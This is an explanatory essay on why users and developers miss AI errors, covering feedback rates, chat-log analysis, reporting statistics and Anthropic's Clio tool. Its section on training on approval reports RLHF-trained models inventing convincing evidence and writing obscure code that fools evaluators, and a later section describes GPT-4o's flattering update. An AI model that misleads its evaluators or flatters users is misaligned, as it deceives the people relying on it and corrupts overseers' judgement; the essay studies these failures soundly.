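Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 34.82% of comparisons, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. The second figure is weak evidence that programmers were drawn to wrong answers. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly, so someone who ignored correctness would have picked wrong answers about 62.5% of the time. With only about 20 such preferences, the gap between that and 77.27% could easily be chance. The 39.34% figure is better evidence of whether participants noticed errors, though it too comes from a few dozen judgements.

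Today's models write far better code than GPT-3.5, so the study is weak evidence of how often they are wrong. A lower error rate also does not mean that users catch a larger share of the errors. If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice on average.

### Training on approval

If people approve some kinds of wrong answer, training a model to win approval may teach it to give more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with small models from 2023 and 2024. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

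In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from a public chatbot comparison site. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because programmers in a pilot study had checked code with only two or three simple tests of their own.

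The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
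| Reading, public chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and some of its wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

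In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this came from flaws in the training setup. The software cut the reading passages so short that, by their estimate, about 88% of the training questions were impossible to answer. The reward models saw none of the passage. With both flaws, training could only teach the model to sound right.

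Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and revised instructions. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to about 72%. The full passages alone don't explain this result. When the researchers shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments.

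Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges without time to read a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of very poor supervision, but a less convincing one of the paper's claim to have studied a standard training process, especially as the paper didn't mention these choices.

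The programming result is more reliable, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. The rates measured before training also remain largely valid despite the criticism. Before anyone had trained the models to win approval, paid evaluators who were trying to find the right answer approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback has already rewarded misleading answers in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. They distinguish these ratings from the judgements of paid annotators.

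### Advice that users come to regret

Some errors become noticeable only after the user has rated the answer. Suppose a model tells a tenant that a lease contains no automatic renewal. The tenant clicks thumbs-up, signs the lease, and discovers the mistake 11 months later. If 5% of users notice such an error on the first day and 60% notice it within a year, the relevant noticing probability for a rating button is 5%, because people click it soon after reading the answer. Users who notice later may have forgotten the conversation, or the developer may have replaced the model.

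Users can also notice a harm without realizing that an AI error caused it. Someone who takes too much of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may feel tired for weeks and blame work.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, provides some evidence on advice that users act on. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the AI could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. Of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. Its user ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

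Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval fell well below average if users had adopted the AI's moral judgements or acted on its scripts. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average if users had come to believe something false, because they did not know they were wrong and so had no reason to complain.

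The drop in approval is partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. If a user regretted an action but never returned to the conversation, the data do not show that regret. Each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful advice. Anthropic, which conducted the study with outside researchers, cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

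A response can have disempowerment potential without being wrong. For example, a script for a difficult conversation may be good advice even if the user relies on it too heavily. The result for false beliefs is the most relevant to missed errors, and those ratings were higher when they should have been lower.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall. The reward model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering answers, but it did not reliably select against such answers either.

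### The GPT-4o update

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It had not isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case does not prove that they caused the flattery.

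The checks before release also depended heavily on users' approval. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

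The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The speed of this reversal is evidence that users can help expose errors. People complained publicly about the flattery, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched over the weekend, although it doesn't say how much the complaints contributed. Users could like the update on average and still expose its fault, because only a minority need to notice it. If one user in a thousand notices and complains, a test with 2,000 users produces two complaints, which are easy to overlook, while a release to 100 million users produces 100,000. The flattery also appeared in conversations on many subjects, so people who had asked different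 things could recognise the same fault, whereas a wrong answer about one unusual drug combination appears only to people who ask about it.

Users catch many individual errors too. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study recognised about 61% of wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected more than half of the wrong answers they saw before the model's extra training. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Complaints are therefore a good place to look for errors, even if many are unfounded.

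Thumbs-up ratings are less useful for finding errors. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users rate all of them, approving 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The developer receives 105 thumbs-down, 60 of them on wrong answers, so reviewing those 105 answers would uncover most of the errors. The other 40 errors are among the 895 answers with a thumbs-up, and they are likely to be the more convincing ones. A developer who fixes only what users reject will leave these errors in place, and one who trains on the ratings will reward them.

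## Who reports an error, and what silence means

Users who notice an error may not report it. The reporting probability, the chance that a noticed error leads to feedback the developer can see, differs between channels. A programmer who spots an invented function will often point it out in the next message, because that may produce working code, but will rarely click thumbs-down. A developer who looks only at ratings therefore sees far fewer of the errors users notice than one who also searches conversations.

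### Why people report errors

Effort and expected benefit explain much of this difference. A thumbs-down takes a second, but it interrupts the user's work and mainly helps other people later. A correction takes longer to write but may get the user a better answer at once. Users of Google's coding assistant showed approval or annoyance in their messages more than 13 times as often as they rated an answer. According to Nam and colleagues, ratings were scarce because users lacked the motivation to interrupt their work.

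In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, including 78 who explained why they had not used the feedback features.

| Reason for not giving feedback | Share of the 78 |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 34.6% |
| Not enough time or interest | 26.9% |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 21.8% |
| Unsure how to do it | 9.0% |
| Other | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfied, but expected no improvement | 1.3% |

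Only about a fifth said they stayed silent because they were satisfied. Twice as many hadn't known about the feedback option or how to use it, which a developer can change by redesigning the page.

The design also affects what people report. In the whole sample, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once, but only 29% had written a comment. Commenters mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve the product, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. Only 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI, so most had little evidence that their comments made a difference. Users also could not change a rating after sending it, even if they discovered months later that an answer they had approved was wrong.

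Confidence matters because a user who only suspects an error may not want to call it one. About 78% of respondents felt able to judge systems such as ChatGPT. Confidence was somewhat higher among younger people and those who often followed AI topics, and people who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but these associations were weak. Language and internet access were the two most common barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. The survey probably understates the language barrier because many participants came from a paid research site, where the researchers accepted only fluent English speakers.

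The survey is a poor guide to how often people give feedback. The researchers also advertised it on AI forums, and screened the paid participants with a question about giving feedback. Among respondents who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Programmers at Google rated an answer in only 2% of their conversations. The products and users differ, but a gap this large suggests the survey attracted people unusually keen to give feedback, or that respondents overestimated how often they did.

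Skill with chatbots may also affect who speaks up. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label about 21,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill and for signs of failure. By these labels, 64% of conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. The failure was visible in the user's messages in 59% of the most skilled users' failed conversations, but in only 12% of the least skilled users'. A developer who counted only visible failures would therefore find about 38 per 100 conversations with the most skilled users and three per 100 with the least skilled, a 13-fold difference, when the difference in all labeled failures was less than threefold.

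This result is partly circular, because the labelling model rated users' skill from the same conversations and counted questioning and refining the answers as a sign of skill. The figures also don't show whether an unskilled user who said nothing missed the error or decided not to mention it.

### Four kinds of silence

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge, which is far too long, and the conversation ends there. The user may have believed the answer, or they may have known it was wrong and either not cared enough to say so or looked elsewhere. The developer sees only a conversation that ended after one answer, and a satisfied user might have left the same record if the answer had been right.

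When users rarely report errors, silence is very weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users notice 40 of the errors and report 5% of those, so the developer hears about two. Of the 998 answers without a complaint, 98 are wrong. That is 9.8%, compared with 10% of all answers. If users noticed 90% of errors and reported 90% of those, the error rate among answers without a complaint would fall to about 2%, and silence would be fairly good evidence that an answer is right.

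What silence means also depends on the task. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of copying. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoy it. Suppose users like 80% of answers of both kinds and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 60% of the factual answers they like, they still liked 62% of the factual answers they didn't copy. If they copy only 2% of the conversational replies they like, they liked almost 80% of the replies they didn't copy. Not copying is therefore weak evidence that a user disliked a factual answer, and almost no evidence that they disliked a conversational reply.

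Potts and Sudhof's earlier paper, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), estimates how many AI failures users don't openly signal. They used AI models to check 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for failures, such as wrong answers or answers that missed what the user wanted. The models found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures the user gave no open sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was clearly visible, and 9% were mixed. Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often check the result.

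The 79% figure is hard to interpret because in most of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no later message in which to object. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The labels also come from AI models, which had to infer from the text that something had gone wrong. The most common pattern they found was a user leaving, and some of those users may have been satisfied.

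Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original prompts to four newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to below 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. We can learn little about users from how many were invisible, because all of these were single-message conversations and no user saw the new answers.

### Feedback in the next message

When a conversation continues, the next message may show what the user thought of the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included pointing out an error, with or without a correction, rephrasing a request, and asking for missing information.

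By this definition, feedback was common. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, after the researchers dropped one faulty conversation, it appeared in 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

Other studies of chat logs have found far less feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also used WildChat, but had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages as negative, neutral or positive. The table shows what share of messages after the first contained any feedback.

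| Logs and study | Labelled by | Messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Liu and colleagues | Researchers | 92% |
| LMSYS, Liu and colleagues | Researchers | 72% |
| WildChat, Peng and colleagues | AI model | 18% |
| Google coding assistant, Nam and colleagues | AI model | About 10% |

The LMSYS figure is high partly because earlier researchers had chosen those conversations for containing feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but a small one in which a few long conversations supplied many of the messages. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues counted "Could you label the y-axis?" as negative feedback, although the user may have been suggesting an improvement to a graph that contained no error. Peng and colleagues counted only messages that openly expressed a judgement. Neither total shows how often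 users report errors, because neither counts corrections alone.

Software also has to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to identify feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 35.9% of the feedback messages (its recall), and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision). At those rates, for every 1,000 feedback messages, it would miss 641 and wrongly flag about 229 others. On an easier test with short extracts, recall rose to 69.2% and precision to 100%. A newer model would probably do better, but any detector's misses lower the reporting probability, because the developer never sees those messages. If users notice 40% of errors and object to half of those, a detector with 35.9% recall brings only about 7% of all errors to the developer's attention.

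Even when the software classifies a message correctly, the user may have praised a bad answer or criticised a good one. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read the conversations, they saw users praise models for complying with inappropriate requests, and some LMSYS users seemed to use praise to encourage a model to do something harmful. Peng and colleagues found users who objected when a model had correctly refused a request.

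A few such mistakes can have a large effect on training. Peng and colleagues sorted users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and left out the neutral ones. Another AI model checked the negative labels and corrected about 572 in which the user had objected to a justified refusal. They then trained two reward models on the remaining 186,000 examples. With the corrections, the smaller model ranked the refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections also reduced how often it ranked helpful answers to harmless requests higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

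But refusals do not explain most negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback. Most complaints seem to be about answers the user found unsatisfactory.

At the "positive engagement" level, Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign that the previous answer was good. This is a reasonable measure of satisfaction, but a user who believes a false statement about a medicine may well ask a relevant question about how to take it, and the system would then record the error as a success.

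### Silent traders on eBay

Researchers studying online markets faced a similar problem in the 2000s. After each sale on eBay, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. In 51,062 auctions of rare coins in 2002, buyers left a rating 68% of the time, and 99% of those ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated what the silent traders had experienced. Their basic method has four steps:

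1. Assume that each trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reports it truthfully or stays silent.
2. Count each combination of buyer's and seller's ratings, treating silence as a fourth rating. There are 16 combinations.
3. Write the expected frequency of each combination in terms of two sets of unknowns, the chances of each experience and the chances of reporting it.
4. Find the values of the unknowns that best fit the 16 counts.

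This works because the mix of satisfied and dissatisfied buyers differs between sales that go well for the seller and sales that go badly. A simplified, invented example has 1,000 sales, and every experience is either good or bad. The table covers the 740 sales in which the seller left a rating.

| Seller's rating | Buyer positive | Buyer negative | Buyer silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 448 | 24 | 208 | 680 |
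| Negative | 16 | 8 | 36 | 60 |

Let g be the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves a rating, and b the chance that a dissatisfied buyer does. The number of satisfied buyers in each row is the number of positive ratings divided by g, and the number of dissatisfied buyers is the number of negative ratings divided by b. Together they must equal the row's total:

**448/g + 24/b = 680**

**16/g + 8/b = 60**

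The only solution is g = 80% and b = 20%. If buyers left 600 positive and 50 negative ratings across all 1,000 sales, then 750 buyers were satisfied and 250 were not. That is a satisfaction rate of 75%, even though 92% of the ratings were positive.

The example assumes that buyers decide whether to leave a rating based only on their own experience. Real eBay traders also returned favours and feared retaliation, so Dellarocas and Wood built a fuller model that used the order and timing of ratings. They estimated that 79% of buyers were satisfied, 20% mildly dissatisfied and just under 1% very dissatisfied. When the seller had not yet rated them, satisfied buyers left a rating 68% of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers less than 3%, and very dissatisfied buyers about 79%. The last figure is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 52% to 97%, but very dissatisfied buyers were clearly more likely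 to leave a rating than mildly dissatisfied ones.

Silence was informative on eBay because most satisfied buyers left a rating. The basic model's estimates imply that more than half of silent buyers were mildly dissatisfied. Nearly all chatbot users are silent, so the silent group has much the same mix of satisfied and dissatisfied users as the whole.

Later figures also suggest that eBay's ratings hid problems. According to *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a Digitopoly blog post about another study, 1% of 44 million US transactions in October 2011 led to a formal dispute, but only 0.39% drew negative feedback. Biased ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type exceeded 95%. Ratings of one version of a chatbot accumulate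 as a seller's do, but a wrong answer to an unusual question may never get a second rating.

The eBay method is hard to apply to chatbots because most conversations have only one human participant. It might work where a customer and a human support agent both rate the same chatbot answer. A developer could also use a model grader as the second rater, but the grader would have to report errors truthfully. Dellarocas and Wood prove that their equations have no unique solution without some restriction of this kind on what people report. The method also estimates only how satisfied people were, so it would miss any error that the user believed.

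### Repeated reports of one problem

City governments rely on residents to report fallen branches, potholes and broken hydrants. If one neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few problems or it may have residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish these explanations by using repeated reports of the same incident:

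1. The first report shows that the incident exists, so the count starts just after it.
2. The researchers count further reports until the city inspects or fixes the problem, or until a set period ends.
3. They divide the total number of further reports by the total time for which they watched the incidents. This gives the reporting rate.
4. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, one divided by that rate is the average delay before the first report.

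Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 known fallen branches, and the city counts further reports of each branch for ten days after the first report. That gives 1,000 branch-days of observation per neighbourhood. If residents send 200 further reports in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second, the rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per branch per day. At those rates, the average delay before a first report is five days in the first neighbourhood and 20 days in the second. A branch that stayed down for ten days would go unreported 14% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second.

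The researchers applied a version of this method to reports about street trees in New York and about roads and water in Chicago. After they accounted for the type and severity of the problem, some neighbourhoods still reported three times as quickly as others. New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and denser populations tended to report faster. For a typical dangerous tree, the estimated delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a root or sewer problem, which residents often can't see, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting rates therefore reflect how easily people notice a problem as well as how willing they are to report it.

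Liu and colleagues say the method suits public incidents that several people encounter independently, and may also suit software bugs. They do not expect it to work easily for private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Some chatbot faults are public in this sense. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning affected many programmers, and a developer could count repeated reports of it to compare how quickly different groups of users report problems. The developer would need software that recognises when differently worded complaints describe the same fault. They would also have to allow for how many people in each group encountered it, and for complaints prompted by other people's posts, which are not independent.

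Most wrong answers reach few people. If a chatbot gives one person a wrong figure for a rare tax rule, nobody else can report that answer. The developer could group similar answers, but would still need a first report to know that the group contained an error.

### Logs that cover everyone

Behavioural logs seem to avoid these difficulties because they include people who never rate or complain. Peng and colleagues provide good evidence for this approach with a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages. Its larger version scored 65.6% on a benchmark of factual correctness, slightly higher than any of the eight conventional reward models compared.

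That model still learned only from messages in which users appeared to react. In the first sample from WildChat, 82% of follow-up messages expressed no clear judgement. Logs record every user's actions, but an error appears in them only if it changes what a user does.

Even then, the developer may misread the change. At Google, conversations with negative messages averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones, so a developer who treated long conversations as successes would often be counting frustrated users. The software that scored users' moods also misclassified pasted error messages as anger, and Nam and colleagues had to add a step to separate them from the user's own words.

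The effect of an error on behaviour depends on the noticing probability, n. If users who miss an error behave as they would after a correct answer, then

**P(action | error) − P(action | correct) = n × (P(action | noticed error) − P(action | correct))**

Suppose users rephrase their question after 60% of the errors they notice and 10% of all other answers. If they notice half of a model's coding errors, they will rephrase after 35% of those errors, which is easy to distinguish from the 10% rate for correct answers. If they notice only 5% of its errors about drug interactions, they will rephrase after 12.5%. Users might also rephrase drug questions 2.5 percentage points more often because the subject is complicated. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer would have to compare reactions to answers it already knew to be right or wrong.

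## Why rare, expert and novel questions are missed most

Rarity, expertise and novelty often occur together, but each makes errors hard to find for a different reason. Errors about drug interactions are hard to find in logs because few users know enough to notice them. Other errors are missed because hardly anyone asks the question, or because the question is so new that the developer has no category or test for it.

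A question is rare if few people ask it. For example, a model may be asked how to set the clock on a 1987 oven only twice a year. Rarity is the only difficulty here, since the user can check the answer by pressing the buttons and the developer can categorize a complaint under household appliances.

A question that takes expert knowledge to answer can be very common. Thousands of people a day might ask whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and any large developer will have a category for medicines. But most of the people asking can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

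A novel query is a type of question that rarely or never appears in earlier logs and tests. On the day a phone maker moves a familiar setting, a million people may ask where it went. They will find out at once if the answer is wrong, but the AI's developer has no earlier conversations to compare with theirs, and its benchmarks don't include the question.

Some questions are rare, expert and novel at once. A hospital pharmacist might ask how to adjust the dose of a drug that went on sale last month for a dialysis patient with a rare enzyme deficiency. Perhaps five people will ask that question this year, few of them could check the answer, and nothing like it appears in earlier logs.

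In the formula for expected reports, rare questions have a lower number of errors, and expert questions have a lower probability that users notice each error. Novelty can also lower that probability, because users have little to check the answer against, but much of its effect comes after a report arrives, when staff have no suitable category for it. Novelty is also temporary, and the question about the phone setting may be one of the most common in the logs within a week.

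### Specialists and laypeople with the same question

The chance that an expert question leads to a report depends on who asks it. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about drug doses and gets 10% of them wrong, regardless of who asks.

| Invented figures | Pharmacists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 900 |
| Noticing probability | 70% | 5% |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 1% |
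| Expected reports | 3.5 | 0.45 |

Pharmacists receive 10% of the wrong answers but send 89% of the reports, so the developer will see these errors mostly in pharmacists' wording, which includes drug names and kidney readings. A fix that works for those questions may not help a patient who asks about "my blood thinner and my bad kidneys".

Specialists and laypeople also ask different questions. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, had its users' résumés, so it could compare professions. It sorted job titles into 12 groups, analysed 583,043 opening prompts from October 2024 to September 2025, and found that specialists ask harder questions in their own field, above all in law and medicine. Specialists may therefore get more wrong answers as well as notice more of them. A developer that doesn't know its users' jobs can't easily separate the two effects.

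### The chance of hearing nothing

If many errors each have a small, independent chance of leading to a report, the number of reports approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number of reports is λ,

**P(no report) = e^(−λ)**

Suppose a model makes one type of error 500 times a month, and each error has a 0.2% chance of leading to a report. The expected number of reports, λ, is 500 × 0.002 = 1, so the chance of no report that month is e^(−1), or about 37%. The exact calculation is 0.998^500, since each error has a 99.8% chance of going unreported, and it also gives about 37%.

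No developer can investigate every single complaint, so suppose this one investigates a type of error only after ten similar reports in a month.

| Errors a month | Propensity | Expected reports (λ) | Chance of no report | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1 | 37% | 1 in 9 million |
| 500 | 1.2% | 6 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | Under 0.01% | 54% |

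The type with 500 errors a month and a propensity of 0.2% will almost never trigger an investigation, even though the developer receives a report about it in most months. If the developer counted reports over a whole year, the chance of reaching ten reports would rise to 76%. The tenth report would still take ten months on average, and by then the model would have made about 5,000 of these errors.

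The rule also hides the combined harm of many small error types. If there are 200 types like this one, each with 500 errors and one expected report a month, together they account for 100,000 errors and about 200 reports, but probably no type will get more than five reports. A single everyday type with a propensity of 1.2% will produce 100 reports from only about 8,300 errors and be at the top of the developer's list.

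If a developer knows the propensity, they can use the absence of reports to estimate an upper limit on the number of errors. When λ is 3, the chance of no report is 5%. So if the propensity is 0.2% and no reports arrive in a month, the developer can be fairly confident that there were no more than 1,500 errors of that type that month. This is weak reassurance for errors that could put someone in hospital, and developers rarely know the propensity.

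Real reports are not independent either. One annoyed user may complain twice, or a social media post may prompt several people to complain. If reports still averaged one a month but always arrived in pairs, a pair would arrive every two months on average, and the chance of receiving no reports in a given month would rise from 37% to 61%.

### Small groups in log analysis

Developers can also search for problems in conversations that nobody complained about. There are too many for people to read, so software groups similar conversations and describes each group. This works well for common topics, but it can lose small groups in several ways.

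Some clustering methods, such as HDBSCAN, look for dense regions of similar conversations and label conversations outside those regions as noise. Twenty scattered questions about a rare disease might belong to no group. Other methods, such as k-means, put every conversation into the nearest group, so the same 20 questions might end up among 1,000 general questions about medicines.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

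1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups them with k-means.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A language model names and describes each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

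The minimum sizes are meant to protect privacy. A description of a very small group might identify a person, and Anthropic also wants to avoid identifying small organisations, such as a business with 15 staff. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could extract private information from Clio's results, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that is too small.

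Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and the developer analyses a random million. A kind of question that comes up 2,000 times a month will appear in the sample about 20 times. Even if the software put all 20 in a group of their own, it would discard the group under a minimum of 50. A larger sample would help, because the minimum is a fixed number rather than a percentage. It would not be very expensive, either. Tamkin and colleagues estimate a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, or about $49,000 for all 100 million.

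A larger sample does not help if the software merges the rare questions into a bigger group. Clio's naming model receives a random 50 summaries from each group, plus 50 from just outside it. If 20 of a group's 1,000 conversations are about the rare disease, the model will get about one of them. It is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. The rare disease will therefore probably not appear in the group's name, which leaves an analyst no reason to look for it in that group.

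Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is a poor tool for finding rare patterns, even when the consequences could be serious, as with one isolated case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for violations of its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, and only a few authorised staff can see the results. These searches can pick up smaller groups, but they are designed to find misuse, so they are unlikely to expose a wrong answer to an innocent question.

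Developers who know what they are looking for can partly solve this problem by filtering conversations before grouping them. Clio can ask a language model a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keep only those that get a yes. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to select conversations about politics and voting. It also ran Clio on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, just after launching that feature, when the company had little experience of what might go wrong. A developer could likewise select all 2,000 conversations about a rare disease and divide them into useful groups, but only after thinking to look for that disease.

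### Models that experts rate differently

When expert questions are a small share of the total, a model can do badly on them without much effect on its average. Some evidence comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players.

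LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) compares models' scores on general prompts with their scores on a category called Arena Expert. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1, both since superseded.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Claude's lead | −5 | +105 |

On an Elo scale, a five-point gap means the models are almost equally likely to win. A 105-point gap means Claude should win about 65% of the time. This pair is extreme because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts than any other model. Of the 139 models compared, those that reason before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, and the others typically lost nine.

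According to Local AI Master, an unofficial guide, the expert category covers the hardest 5.5% of prompts. At that share, a model that won 65% of expert comparisons and 48% of the others would win only 49% overall. A developer looking only at the overall figure would think the model slightly worse than its rival.

Arena's descriptions of the category leave unclear whether it is defined by the user or the prompt. LMArena describes it as the hardest prompts from expert users, and an Arena help page refers to prompts "created by expert contributors". In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, Peter Gostev of Arena describes it as a way to classify prompts and find the harder, more realistic tasks that experts do. If the classification depends on the prompt, a patient who pastes in a pathology report might count as an expert.

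Arena uses language models to sort prompts into other categories, and they miss many of the prompts that belong. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the model chosen in 2025 to label "hard" prompts found 60% of them, and that 79% of its "hard" labels were correct. Four other language models supplied the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement between models rather than with human experts. Labels for expert prompts may be more or less accurate than those for hard prompts.

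Arena's users can also vote that both answers are bad, and Gostev calculated how often they did so when two of the top 25 models competed. Across all prompts, the rate fell from 17–20% before the first reasoning models to about 9% in early 2026. For expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The rate fell less in medicine, finance and law. Gostev suggests that developers may have focused less on those fields, but does not claim to have shown this.

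These figures are not error rates, because voters can reject only the bad answers they recognise. The figures for medicine, finance and law may therefore understate how many answers are wrong. People also ask harder questions now than they did in 2024, which may have concealed some of the improvement. Since July 2026, Arena (2026) has published a separate leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as users' preferences.

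### Estimating how much is still unseen

Most prompts are new. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, examined 355,575 comparisons on Arena from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts were not similar to any prompt from an earlier day. This share settled between 70% and 80% as the collection grew, rather than falling steadily towards zero. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks.

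A prompt can be new, however, without being a novel query. Nobody may ever have asked for a poem about Aunt Margaret's retirement from the fire service, but the developer has seen millions of requests for poems. How often people ask a new kind of question matters more than how often they write a new prompt.

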